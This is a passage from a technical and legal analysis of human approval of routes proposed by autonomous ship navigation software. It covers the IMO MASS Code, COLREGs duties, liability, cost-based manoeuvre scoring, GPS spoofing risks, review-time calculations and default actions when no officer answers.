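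If the approval step is on the bridge, the administration will probably decide whether the existing rules are sufficient. It could reasonably find that they are if a qualified officer is present, keeps a lookout and can steer. An owner who wants to leave the bridge empty will find it harder to argue that they are sufficient. Either way, paragraph 8.7 is a sensible design standard, because an officer needs the same time and information whatever the ship's legal category.

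### The dispute over "autonomous"

Shani Friedman's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), published by the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, analyses an advanced draft of the Code. She argues that the Code contradicts itself by defining an autonomous function as one that works without human intervention while also requiring human oversight and control of it. In her view, paragraph 8.7.2 acknowledges the contradiction by recognising that operation without any human interaction has limitations, but does not resolve it. She doubts that a completely autonomous function, as the Code defines it, could exist in practice.

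She finds the same difficulty in remote operation. If the systems on board and ashore communicate without people, the human element is no longer at the centre of the ship's operation, contrary to what IMO claims. But if people must be involved, the ship may not count as autonomous.

The adopted text partly reconciles autonomy with human oversight. It uses "autonomous" to describe what equipment can do under specified conditions, and most of paragraph 8.7 covers how people must be able to respond. The two ideas are compatible as long as oversight means the ability to step in. With a veto window or supervised autonomous action, for example, a program can turn the ship without help while an officer watches and can stop it.

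They conflict if oversight means checking every decision before it takes effect, since the function would then never act without a person. The words "as appropriate" avoid that result, but a designer cannot tell from them which decisions need a check. Friedman's objection is also strong against the requirement that people always be prepared to take over, because an owner who must keep someone ready gains little from autonomy.

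According to IMO's report of the session, Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on the interaction between people and automation, but the committee put off considering them until a trial period after adoption.

### Duties under the COLREGs and SOLAS

The older treaties bind the ship and those in charge of her whether or not the Code applies. Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires a proper lookout by sight and hearing as well as by all other suitable means. An officer who spends the whole review studying the program's display neglects part of this duty and may miss a boat that the program also missed. Rule 7 warns against assumptions based on scanty information, particularly from radar, which is a reason to question a proposal based on a target that the program has tracked for only a few seconds.

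Rule 8 requires action to avoid a collision to be positive and taken in ample time. The program's calculation and the officer's review both use up some of that time. In the crossing encounter, an officer who is still waiting for a better proposal at minute 15 could be in breach even if the program eventually finds a good turn. Under Rule 2, nothing in the COLREGs excuses the ship, her owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules or the ordinary precautions of seamen, so an officer could hardly rely on the program's recommendation as a complete defence.

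SOLAS regulation V/34-1 protects the master's freedom to reject a proposed route. It forbids the owner, charterer, operating company or anyone else to prevent or restrict the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life at sea or protection of the marine environment. A company therefore cannot order its masters to accept every route the program proposes. Indirect pressure is harder to judge. A target for the share of proposals accepted, or a long form after each rejection, might discourage masters from rejecting routes. The regulation names only the master, so the company's procedures should extend the same protection to officers of the watch. Under the MASS Code, companies are also expected to preserve the master's overriding authority.

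### Whether clicking "approve" is enough

None of these rules states that pressing a button fulfils the approver's duty. Under the Code, the master's approval of a voyage plan should include verifying that the plan is correct. For avoidance turns, the Code calls only for people to be able to verify decisions. An officer who approves every proposed turn without reading it might comply with paragraph 8.7, but would probably breach the duties to keep a lookout and assess the risk of collision.

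Neves da Luz argues that human oversight requires a person who can evaluate a system's output, understand its limits and act against it, and that merely receiving or confirming the output is not enough. His larger concern is what he calls a capability gap, in which someone is responsible on paper but lacks the means to do the job. He thinks this is more likely than autonomous ships leaving nobody responsible, which is what many people worry about.

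His argument starts from the Code's requirement for a responsible human master. What that master can do depends on the ship's equipment and the company. Sensors limit what the system perceives, the interface affects what the master understands, communications determine whether information arrives in time, and the company writes the procedures. An administration can approve an arrangement that names a master without ensuring that these parts work together.

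He identifies four things to examine, each of which bears on an approval gate:

- Information: can the approver tell why the program proposed this turn and whether its data are sound?
- Time: does a meaningful opportunity to intervene remain once the proposal appears?
- Organisation: is it clear who may approve, reject or take control?
- Evidence: can investigators later establish what the approver saw and whether intervention was realistic? (The Code asks ships to keep logs, which "Preventing rubber-stamping and testing for it" covers.)

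Suppose own ship's program presents the 30° turn only at minute 4, without showing the radar tracks it is based on. The turn is due at minute 5, so the officer has one minute to review it and no data on the screen to check it against. If the turn leads to a collision, the log will show that a qualified officer approved it. The officer could have rejected it, but had no good basis for doing so.

On paper, the Code closes this gap by calling for ample time, sufficient information and an independent override. But it sets no measure for "ample" or "sufficient", and a master who joins a finished ship cannot redesign its screens. Da Luz offers his four points as a way of reading the Code and says they are not a new legal test. He cites no incidents, so he identifies a risk without showing how common it is. His argument still gives designers a practical standard: they should not make an officer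 responsible for catching an error the officer could not have detected in the time allowed.

### Liability

The MASS Code does not allocate liability. *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, points to other maritime liability regimes instead. *Act now, not later*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, expects flag states, coastal states and ultimately the courts to settle who pays. It gives the example of an autonomous ship that hits a fishing boat in open sea after its navigation system makes a wrong decision. The owner, the operator of the remote control centre and others might all be liable.

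The main treaty on collisions is the 1910 Collision Convention, which divides liability between ships according to their fault. The Comité Maritime International, an international association of maritime lawyers, says in its *Report of the CMI IWG SubGroup March 2025* (2025) that a collision involving a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) raises no particular issue if the MASS counts as a "vessel" under the convention.

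An approval gate adds a human act for a court to examine. Suppose the officer approves the 30° turn and own ship strikes a fishing boat that its radar missed. If the boat was plainly visible from the bridge, the officer was at fault for not keeping a proper lookout. If the officer had no time to look, the fault may lie with the company that set up the gate, or with the manufacturer. In a claim between the two vessels, the officer's fault and the company's would usually both count against own ship, but the difference matters to the officer's career and to any claim by own ship's owner against the manufacturer. If nobody was careless, the fishing boat's owner may have to bear the loss under a fault-based system.

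Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, would avoid that outcome. According to IMO's report, one state raised it at the May 2026 session as a possibility for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The Comité Maritime International group also discussed whether those who want to gain from using a MASS should bear a higher level of liability. The counterargument was that such ships are very expensive, and that a shortage of seafarers may force owners to use them. Also, if strict liability applied only above a certain level of autonomy, an owner might add a nominal approval button to stay below it, and the officer who pressed the button would take the blame.

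Some national rules may settle part of this sooner. Haynes Boone's *UK sets out the future regulation of autonomous vessels* describes British plans under which the master of a MASS would keep overall responsibility for the vessel and its compliance with regulations. A person or entity based or registered in the UK would also be accountable in certain circumstances, such as corporate negligence or an accident where the authorities cannot take enforcement action against the master. This would at least prevent a company from leaving all the responsibility with an approver who is outside the jurisdiction of British courts.

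### The road to a binding code

The Maritime Safety Committee will hold its next session, MSC 112, from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The session's main task on autonomous ships is to design the trial period, which IMO calls the experience-building phase. The working group ran out of time to discuss a framework in May and is due to develop one in December, along with a reporting template and specifications for a shared data store.

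Da Luz wants the phase to examine near misses, failed interventions and attempts to override the system under time pressure, rather than just count voyages without casualties. Even many safe voyages reveal little about an approver if the program never proposed a bad route. For approval gates, it would also help to record how long each review took and how often officers rejected a proposal.

IMO plans to develop the binding code from 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. In May, several delegations called that schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. According to IMO's report, the working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption. Merchant ships often trade for 25 years or more, so a ship fitted with an approval gate today may well still be in service when binding rules arrive. Its owner would be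 wise to make the review time, the screens and the override easy to change.

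## How the program produces a route proposal, and how it goes wrong

Many collision avoidance systems simulate possible manoeuvres and choose the one with the best calculated score. An approver who understands that calculation has a better idea of where it can go wrong and which mistakes will show on the screen.

### Simulating and scoring manoeuvres

Model predictive control is a method of steering a machine by predicting where each possible command would lead, carrying out the best one, and then predicting again. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro (2016), in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, adapted it for ships. Their program works through a fixed list of commands in six steps:

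1. It combines 13 course offsets, from 90° to port to 90° to starboard in steps of 15°, with four engine commands: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full astern. That makes 52 candidates, including carrying on as planned.
2. It simulates own ship's track under each candidate, allowing for how she turns and for wind and current.
3. It predicts the track of every other ship, normally as a straight line from her latest position, course and speed.
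4. It gives each candidate a cost.
5. It selects the candidate with the lowest cost and sends it to the autopilot.
6. It repeats the whole process about every five seconds with new sensor data.

The program always finds the best-scoring candidate on the list in a predictable time, but a better manoeuvre may be missing from the list. Allowing one change of command partway through would help, though it would raise the number of candidates from 52 to 2,704.

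For each candidate, the cost H is:

H = max (C × R + κ × μ) + f + g

R is the collision risk, which is zero if the ships stay further apart than a chosen safe distance. Inside that distance, with the typical settings, halving the distance between the ships multiplies R by 16, and halving the time until they reach that point doubles R. C grows with the square of the ships' relative speed, so a fast impact is penalized more than a slow one. μ is 1 if the candidate breaks Rule 14 (head-on) or Rule 15 (crossing) and 0 otherwise, and κ is the weight given to a breach. The program evaluates the part in brackets for every ship at every moment and keeps only the highest value, so a candidate with one close pass can get the same value as a candidate with three.

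The other two terms apply to the manoeuvre as a whole. The term f penalises departures from the planned course and speed and changes from the last command, with heavier penalties for turning to port. The term g penalises going near shallow water or land.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that adds together seven costs: one for collision risk, two for the COLREGs, two for leaving the planned course and speed, and two for changing the previous course and speed. Separate costs also make it possible to explain a proposal, which "What to show the person who must decide" covers.

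The original method was designed for a program that acts at once and corrects itself five seconds later. If an officer must approve the manoeuvre first, the program recalculates 60 times during a five-minute review and may select a different manoeuvre before the officer answers. The penalty for changing commands makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Jose and colleagues dealt with the timing by running the simulation forward to the moment when the program would first leave the planned route, and presenting that manoeuvre in advance. The designer must still decide whether the officer's approval covers only the turn on the screen or also the program's later corrections to it.

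### Scoring the crossing encounter

The following penalties are invented and much simpler than Johansen's, but they show how the weights decide the outcome. A candidate gets a penalty of 10 × (2 − CPA) if the CPA is under 2 miles, plus 0.1 for each degree of turn, plus 20 for turning to port. The CPAs assume that own ship turns instantly at minute 0.

| Candidate | CPA (miles) | Collision risk | Size of turn | Turn to port | Total cost |
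|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0.35 | 16.5 | 0 | 0 | 16.5 |
| 30° to starboard | 1.95 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 60° to starboard | 4.11 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 30° to port | 2.63 | 0 | 3.0 | 20 | 23.0 |

The program proposes 30° to starboard. Without the penalty for turning to port, it would propose 30° to port, with a total penalty of 3.0. That turn gives a wider passing distance, but it takes own ship across the other ship's bow, about three miles ahead of her, which Rule 15 discourages. An officer who checked only the CPA would have no reason to object.

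Similarly, in one of Johansen's simulations, own ship had to keep clear of several ships crossing from starboard, but turned to port and passed ahead of five of them. The program counts a breach of the rules only when ships come within a set distance, and these stayed outside it. If that distance were 2 miles, the port turn in the table would also incur no rule penalty, since it keeps the ships at least 2.63 miles apart.

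The weights can also produce a bad proposal in a situation nobody considered when choosing them. Suppose a shoal rules out both starboard turns. Holding course scores 16.5 and turning to port scores 23. The program picks the lowest score, so it proposes to hold course despite the close pass. Halving own ship's speed would give a CPA of about 2.5 miles and take her behind the other ship, but the program can't propose it because the list contains no speed changes. Johansen and colleagues warn that the settings affect one another and take time to tune, and that choosing them involves economic, ethical and legal questions as well as the COLREGs.

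Waiting for approval also changes the result. If own ship turns at minute 5, the 30° turn gives a CPA of 1.5 miles and has a cost of 8.1, while the 60° turn gives a CPA of 3.2 miles and still has a cost of 6.0. The larger turn has the lower cost from just before minute 3, so by these costs the proposal in the running example, 30° to starboard at minute 5, is only second best. A program whose proposals need approval should score its candidates from the time when the ship is likely to turn, rather than from the time of the calculation.

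### Other methods, and voyage routes

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a simpler system that picks the ship with the highest collision risk, cuts the throttle to half and turns a fixed angle to starboard. An officer can easily predict what it will do, but a fixed turn to avoid one ship may lead towards another.

Other planners refine the cost function. Penalising every degree of turn favours small alterations, but Rule 8 calls for changes large enough for the other ship to notice. The planner in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) therefore uses a cost function that favours one clear change of course or speed. The planner in *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles* (2019) can disregard the rules on which way to turn, for example when the other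 ship is breaking them, but then requires a wider passing distance. *On collision risk assessment for autonomous ships using scenario based mpc* (Tengesdal, 2020) replaces the single predicted track with an estimated probability of collision, based on the uncertainty in the other ship's position and velocity.

Programs that plan voyages also look for the route with the lowest total, in this case of time and fuel over days. A typical one uses the forecast to estimate the time and fuel each possible leg would take, discards legs that break limits on depth or weather, and finds the best route through the rest. One program can also start from another's route. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs* describes a system with three layers: the top one plans an energy-efficient route, the middle one adjusts it for traffic, and the bottom one handles emergencies. An officer reviewing a turn from such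 a system is seeing a change to a route that another calculation produced, and the turn may be sensible even if that route was poor.

### The Chalmers study: do navigators agree with the program?

Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, compared navigators' own plans with proposals from Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a product of the Finnish company Wärtsilä. They ran AIM in the bridge simulator at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. AIM shows one main suggestion and some alternatives. If the officer accepts a turn while track control is on, the ship makes the turn automatically. AIM only advises on speed, because the officer normally has to carry out speed changes by hand.

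Nineteen Swedish navigators took part, seven of them final-year students. They sailed three scenarios, each with three ships meeting in good visibility and calm weather, and each navigator handled one ship. Some runs had AIM and some did not, and nobody sailed the same scenario both with and without it. Before each run, the navigators wrote down which ship they would act for, what they would do and what they expected the others to do. The account is unclear on whether those with AIM had already seen its suggestions when they wrote their answers. If they had, this could have inflated the agreement.

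| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Navigator and AIM acted for the same ship | 44 of 56 (79%) |
| Navigator's plan matched AIM's main suggestion | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| Navigator's forecast of another ship matched AIM's main suggestion for her | 56 of 110 (51%) |
| Navigator's forecast matched what the other ship did, at least roughly | 67 of 109 (61%) |
| Navigator kept to the original plan, at least roughly | 51 of 58 (88%) |

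The 73% includes looser matches. In only 17 of the 40 matches was the navigator's plan virtually the same as AIM's. In the other 23, the navigator chose the same type of manoeuvre but might have made it later and larger. Much of that difference arose because the researchers had set AIM to look 24 minutes ahead, and the further ahead it looks, the earlier and gentler the turns it suggests. They had also set the minimum CPA at half a mile. When AIM can't find a solution that meets the minimum, it lowers the minimum and alerts the officer, who needs to notice that the proposal now meets a weaker standard.

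In 11 of the 29 cases assessed for AIM's influence, the navigator probably dropped the original plan for AIM's suggestion. That is a large share given that navigators were free to ignore the program, but the study doesn't establish whether the changes made the encounters safer. In interviews, navigators were more forgiving of later mismatches if AIM's first suggestions had matched their plans. Those who saw an early mismatch tended to dismiss the program altogether, and neither reaction depends on whether the current suggestion is good.

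A program and a navigator can also make the same mistake, so their agreement does not show that a route is correct. The percentages are rough because they come from only 19 people and three scenarios, but they suggest that an officer who has to approve routes will often see a proposal that differs from their own plan without being plainly wrong, and will have to judge whether the difference matters.

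### Errors an approver has to catch

| Error | Does the display show it? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A ship is missing | No | Lookout, another sensor |
| A ship is in the wrong place | Only if she jumps or her speed is absurd | Radar compared with AIS, a compass bearing |
| Another ship turns unexpectedly | Not until she starts to turn | Local knowledge, watching her heading |
| The program applies the wrong rule | The turn is visible, but the reason may not be | The officer's own reading of the encounter |
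| The water is too shallow | Usually, if the chart and the ship's draught are right | A detailed chart check, the echo sounder |
| The ships have agreed something by radio | No | The officer's memory or notes |
| Own ship's position is false | Often not | Radar ranges, visual bearings, depth |

**Missing and misplaced ships.** A program can avoid only the ships in its data. In the Chalmers simulator, AIM received AIS data but no radar data, so at sea the same installation would have missed any boat without an AIS transmitter. Jose and colleagues gave their program perfect data on the other ships, as is common in simulations, so their results don't cover this kind of error.

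AIS can also put a ship in the wrong place, because it broadcasts the position her own satellite receiver calculates. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe an hour of disruption near Los Angeles and Long Beach on 29 January 2026. Port officials identified a GPS testing event as the likely cause. The AIS positions of at least seven vessels jumped, and one container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots, but all the affected vessels reached port safely. An officer would notice a speed of 100 knots, but a false position with a plausible speed is much harder to spot. If AIS put the other ship in the crossing encounter three miles too far east, the program would calculate a CPA of about 2.5 miles and propose no course change for own ship, so the officer would have no proposal to reject.

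**Wrong predictions.** Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming other ships will keep to straight tracks can be dangerous. Suppose own ship makes the approved 30° turn to starboard at minute 5, and at the same moment the other ship reaches a turning point on her route and turns 30° to port. The CPA is 0.35 miles, the same as if neither ship had turned. The display would not have warned the officer, though someone who knew the area might have expected the other ship to turn there.

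The program can allow for some of this by testing each candidate against several possible tracks. When Johansen and colleagues added errors of 1 metre per second in speed and 3° in direction to one difficult scenario, own ship stopped and waited instead of weaving between the others. Testing this way makes the program more cautious, so an officer may think its proposals are unnecessary. People aren't reliable forecasters either, as the Chalmers results show, but they adjusted as the encounter developed.

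The COLREGs are hard to formalise. *Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety* (Clement, Dubromel and colleagues, 2024) describes them as ambiguous prose for experienced sailors, and they don't give an angle at which a head-on meeting becomes a crossing. According to *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), some studies set the limit at 15° either side of dead ahead and others at 5°. If two ships meet 10° off dead ahead, a program with the wider limit would expect both to turn to starboard, while one with the narrower limit would expect one of them to hold its course. Johansen and colleagues also left out narrow channels and traffic separation schemes, which have their own rules.

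One Chalmers scenario shows how hard such a proposal can be to judge. A ship was overtaking another with land to starboard, while a third approached head-on from 12 miles away. AIM suggested that the overtaking ship turn to port, although Rule 14 calls for a turn to starboard when ships meet head-on. Weber and colleagues saw reasons for the suggestion, since it kept the ship away from land and the rule arguably didn't yet apply at 12 miles. But AIM advised the approaching ship to turn to starboard, and if both ships had followed its advice, they might have ended up in a new crossing encounter. Only one participant had considered the port turn. An officer could easily see the direction of the turn on the screen, but would have had difficulty deciding whether it was wrong.

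AIM checks a suggested route for hazards within 0.1 miles on either side. At 15 knots, a ship that starts a 30° turn one minute late ends up about 0.125 miles off the planned track, outside the water the program checked. The program should therefore repeat the depth check when the officer approves the route. It also needs the ship's current draught, and it can't detect a rock that is missing from the chart.

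Officers can overlook shallow water even when alarms warn them about it. In September 2024, the US Navy supply ship *Big Horn* ran aground off Oman after her captain ordered a shortcut through shallow water. Baird Maritime's *Probe reveals US Navy oiler ran aground in Arabian Sea* reports that the course change set off alarms on the bridge, and that investigators found no sign that anyone had acknowledged them or thoroughly reviewed the new track. A person chose that route, but an approver who ignored the same alarms would also let through a program's route across shallow water.

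**Agreements by radio.** In a study by Jose and colleagues, four experienced officers watched videos of encounters and accepted or declined the program's manoeuvre. In one encounter with two approaching ships, three officers declined because they wanted to arrange a manoeuvre with the other ships that departed from the COLREGs. The program could not contact those ships, and it could not take into account an agreement that an officer had already made.

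Such agreements carry their own risks. Official guidance warns against using radio to avoid collisions, and Weber and colleagues note that in a significant number of collisions, at least one ship had been trying to avoid the collision by radio. The participants in their study hardly used radio. An officer who makes an agreement should be able to enter it into the system, or the program will keep proposing manoeuvres that break it.

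### False satellite positions

Jamming drowns out satellite signals so that a receiver loses its position, while spoofing replaces them with false signals that the receiver treats as real. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains how the two can work together. Strong jamming makes the receiver lose the true satellites, and while searching for them it locks on to the louder false signals. He attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference, at a total cost of nearly $100 million.

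The *MSC Antonia*, a 304-metre container ship bound from Sudan to Jeddah, grounded near the Eliza Shoals on 10 May that year. Her AIS track contained large jumps, one of which put her some 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). A casualty report by Lloyd's List Intelligence treated the jumps as evidence of GPS jamming, and its analysis also pointed to spoofing. To those on the bridge, the ship seemed to have jumped hundreds of miles south and set off in a new direction, according to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*. The crew became disoriented, and the salvage took more than five weeks. These accounts rely largely on tracking data and commercial analysts rather than an official investigation, so the cause is probable but not established.

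The crew can tell from jumps of that size that something is wrong, but a false position that drifts slowly away from the true one gives no such warning. The program checks the depth along a track that the ship isn't on, and the electronic chart shows the ship in the same wrong place, so the proposal passes the program's check and looks safe to the crew when they review it on the chart. Radar still measures the distance and bearing of other ships correctly, because it measures them from the ship itself, so a turn may clear the traffic as calculated but run the ship aground.

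An officer near the coast can check the ship's position without satellites by taking a radar range to a charted headland or a compass bearing of a lighthouse. If the result is half a mile from the position on the chart, the officer should reject the proposal and take the ship off track control, which is steering by the same false position.

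## Setting the time for review, and what happens without an answer

An officer needs a minute or two to take a radar range or a compass bearing, and the two ships keep getting closer in the meantime. The designer has to work out how long the officer can spend on such checks before the proposed turn would no longer work, and what the ship should do if the officer never answers.

### Working out the review time

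The calculation starts from the latest moment at which the manoeuvre still works and subtracts everything else that takes time:

Review time = latest start − tracking and computing − turning − margin

The latest start depends on how close the ships may pass. Suppose the limit in the crossing encounter is a CPA of 1 mile. After t minutes on the original courses, the other ship is 6.5 − 0.25t miles east and 6 − 0.25t miles north of own ship. If own ship then turns 30° to starboard instantly, the CPA in miles is:

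CPA = 1.946 − 0.0915t

The CPA drops to 1 mile at 10.3 minutes. For a 60° turn, the CPA is 4.113 − 0.1768t, and it reaches 1 mile at 17.6 minutes.

A proposal at minute 0 would be premature if the radar had only just picked up the other ship, because a radar tracker may take one minute to show the trend of a ship's movement and three minutes to predict it properly. Allowing 2 minutes for tracking and computing, 1 minute for own ship to turn, and 2 minutes of margin leaves 5.3 minutes for review. The proposal therefore appears at minute 2, and the officer has until about minute 7.3 to answer.

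The CPA is about 1.5 miles if the officer approves in time for the planned turn at minute 5, and about 1.2 miles if the officer answers at the last moment. The margin keeps the second figure 0.2 miles above the limit, to allow for slow steering or an error in the other ship's speed. All three allowances are illustrative, and a designer should replace them with figures from the ship's own trials.

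The CPA limit greatly affects the result. The table uses the same allowances, except that it allows 2 minutes for the 60° turn.

| Smallest acceptable CPA (miles) | Latest start, 30° turn (minute) | Time to review it (minutes) | Latest start, 60° turn (minute) | Time to review it (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 20.4 | 14.4 |
| 1.0 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | None | 14.8 | 8.8 |
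| 2.0 | Already too late at 0 | None | 12.0 | 6.0 |

If an engineer raises the limit from 1 mile to 1.5 to make the program safer, the officer has no time to review a 30° turn. The program could propose a 60° turn instead, but that takes the ship further off her track and through more water that somebody has to check. The larger turn may be more useful as a reserve. If the 30° proposal lapses at minute 7.3, the program can offer 60°, and the officer has until minute 13.6 to answer. By then the ships are only 4 miles apart, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to act early, and the stand-on ship may already have turned.

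Five minutes is probably enough for an officer who is on the bridge and already following the traffic. That leaves time to look to starboard, check the chart and take two compass bearings a couple of minutes apart. It is longer than the one to two minutes in the Norwegian simulator study that "How well people catch bad routes" covers. Five minutes may be too short for an officer who has to come from elsewhere and first find out which ship the proposal concerns.

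### The cost of asking earlier

The program could give the officer more time by making its proposal earlier, but it would have to rely on a worse prediction. Suppose the tracker's estimate of the other ship's course is off by 3°. Ten minutes before minute 0, when the ships are 12.4 miles apart, that error shifts the predicted CPA by 0.32 miles. At minute 0 the shift is 0.23 miles, and at minute 10 it is 0.14 miles.

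An error of 0.32 miles can make a ship that will pass 1.3 miles away appear to pass inside the 1-mile limit, and the officer then has to review an unnecessary turn. The opposite error, in which a dangerous ship appears safe, does less harm at long range because the program has time to correct it.

Better sensors would reduce this error, but they can't show what the other ship's crew will do next. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, note that designers can model weather and obstacles but generally can't know how a person will steer another ship in a complex situation. The earlier the program proposes a route, the more time that person has to do something unexpected.

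A reasonable compromise is for the program to alert the officer early that a conflict may be developing, but request approval only when the predicted breach is clearly larger than the tracking error. In the crossing encounter, the predicted CPA is 0.65 miles inside the limit, so the program can request approval as soon as the track is steady. When a ship is predicted to pass at 0.9 miles, the program can wait, because a small turn will be enough if the conflict proves real.

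### Constrained autonomy

The officer has the whole review time only if present when it starts. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth's idea of constrained autonomy is meant to guarantee this. In his paper in Lee and Rødseth, he compares two kinds of program with similar abilities. Nobody has defined the limits of the first kind, so the officer has to guess how long it is safe to leave the controls. The second kind works within programmed limits, such as the number of nearby ships and their distance. It can detect that a limit is approaching and alert the officer a known time before the officer has to step in. Rødseth argues that the first kind saves no more labour than ordinary automation, since the officer may have to step in at short notice.

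Rødseth and his co-authors later turned the idea into a formal condition:

T_DL > T_MR

T_MR is the maximum response time, the longest the operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. T_DL is the response deadline, the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. The condition requires the slowest response to fit within the shortest deadline, so a fast average response isn't enough. Each function on the ship has its own deadline, and the shortest one applies. If the traffic leaves five minutes but an overheating engine leaves three, the operator has to be ready within three minutes.

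At an approval gate, T_DL is the 5.3 minutes between the proposal and the last moment when an answer is useful. T_MR has to include the review, because an officer who hasn't checked the traffic doesn't yet understand the situation. Suppose a careful review takes up to 3.5 minutes. An officer one minute from the screen then needs up to 4.5 minutes, which meets the condition, but an officer three minutes away needs up to 6.5, which is too long. The second officer would reach the screen with only 2.3 minutes left and would be under pressure to approve the turn without checking it properly.

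The condition also lets designers put a number on the "ample time" in IMO's MASS Code. Under the Code, an autonomous system should detect whether it is operating within its design limits, and one of the example alerts is for a critical system about to exceed them. The Code doesn't specify how far ahead this alert should come, but Rødseth's answer is at least T_MR.

Reliable values for T_MR are scarce. Rødseth and Wennersberg think it very likely that an operator ashore could take over in under a minute, but they base this partly on experiments in which seven seconds seemed enough for car drivers. Taking over a ship is also a different task from checking a proposed route. It is safest to time the ship's own officers and allow enough time for the slower ones.

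T_DL is uncertain too, because another ship may turn and make the automation's prediction wrong. The automation also will not alert the officer to a boat that the radar has missed. An officer who has collapsed will not answer, however long the maximum response time is, so the ship also needs a default for when nobody answers.

### When an approval expires

Suppose the officer approves the 30° turn at minute 4. If own ship turns at once, the CPA is 1.58 miles. If the program delays the turn until minute 12, perhaps to let a third ship clear, the same turn gives a CPA of 0.85 miles, which breaks the limit. To pass at 1.58 miles, own ship would then have to turn about 49°, a different manoeuvre that takes it through different water. An approval therefore needs an expiry time, and some events should void it sooner.

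The expiry time for an approval should depend on the geometry of the encounter. If the designer allows the closest point of approach (CPA) to slip by 0.2 miles from the value the officer saw, approval of the 30° turn lasts about two minutes. Approval should expire sooner when the ships are closing faster, so a single fixed period would be too long for some encounters and needlessly short for others.

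A manoeuvre by the other ship should void the approval if it reduces the CPA too far. If the other ship turns to port just as own ship begins its turn at minute 5, the CPA falls from 1.49 miles to 1.19 for a 5° turn and to 0.88 for a 10° turn. A 10° turn to starboard raises it to about 2.1 miles, so the program can report that turn to the officer without requesting approval again. The tracker takes time to detect any of these turns, so the program has to keep checking after own ship's turn has begun.

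Lost data should void an approval when the program has no other source for the same information. If the radar loses the other ship but AIS still reports her, a warning may be enough. If both lose her, the program is only extending her last known course. A lost or doubtful satellite position also voids the depth check.

If an approval is voided after the turn has begun, the ship should normally keep her new heading while the program alerts the officer and recalculates, because turning back can be dangerous. For example, if own ship turns 30° at minute 5 and returns to 000° at minute 8, she will have lost just enough ground to pass about 30 metres from the other ship, which is effectively a collision.

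Small corrections shouldn't need new approval. An officer couldn't approve every result from a program that recalculates every five seconds, so the officer can approve a range instead: a heading between 030° and 040°, a start before minute 6, a pass at least 1.3 miles behind the other ship, and a track within the strip of water the program has checked. Turning to port, passing ahead or changing speed would need a new proposal. A wider range means fewer interruptions, but the officer then approves manoeuvres that never appeared on the screen, so the program has to check the whole range before offering it.

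A replacement proposal should get its own review time and show what has changed. The program should also ignore a press of "approve" in the first second or two after the proposal changes, in case the officer meant to accept the previous one.

Approvals of voyage routes last much longer, but they depend on forecasts that go out of date. The route should go back to the master for review if a new forecast puts it outside the ship's weather limits, or if a change in draught reduces the water under the keel.

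### Choosing a default

Rødseth and colleagues describe a controller that requests intervention from a person ashore when traffic becomes too dense, and keeps steering in the meantime. If the person doesn't respond by the deadline, the controller puts the ship into what they call a minimum risk condition, for example by stopping and holding position. This is one of several possible defaults.

An officer may not answer because they are asleep, have taken the helm, or are on the bridge wing studying a boat that the program missed. A separate "acknowledge" button helps distinguish an absent officer from one who is still thinking. Pressing it should quieten the alarm without extending the deadline, because the ships are still approaching each other.

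The table shows the effect of each default in the crossing encounter if the default begins at minute 7.3. It assumes that own ship loses speed evenly and takes 12 minutes and 1.5 miles to stop.

| Default | Result |
|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | Crosses ahead, CPA 0.35 miles |
| Make the proposed 30° turn | Passes behind, CPA about 1.2 miles |
| Slow to half speed over 10 minutes | Passes behind, CPA about 1.1 miles |
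| Call a second person | As for holding course, until that person acts |
| Stop | The other ship passes about 2.7 miles ahead |

**Holding course** is the natural default at a gate. It keeps the ship on a track that somebody has checked, and other ships can predict where she will go. It also suits a stand-on ship, at least at first. But it is wrong for a ship that has to give way, as own ship does here. Holding course is also a decision, which the designer made for every future encounter without seeing any of them, and which takes effect when the officer doesn't answer.

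The program can **act on the proposal** if no one answers in time. Officers can then veto a route but no longer have to approve it, so the ship can respond when the officer is absent, but a bad proposal also goes ahead unless someone rejects it. Officers also have less reason to answer once they learn that unanswered proposals go ahead. This default is easier to defend when nobody has acknowledged the alarm than when an officer has acknowledged it and is still checking.

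**Slowing down** keeps the ship on her approved track and gives people more time to respond. In this encounter, it also meets the 1-mile limit if it begins by about minute 8. But a large ship loses speed slowly, and the other crew may not notice the change, whereas a bold turn is easy to see. Slowing down can also create a conflict with a ship that would otherwise have passed clear, and it is usually wrong for a stand-on ship. The program should simulate it like any other manoeuvre before relying on it.

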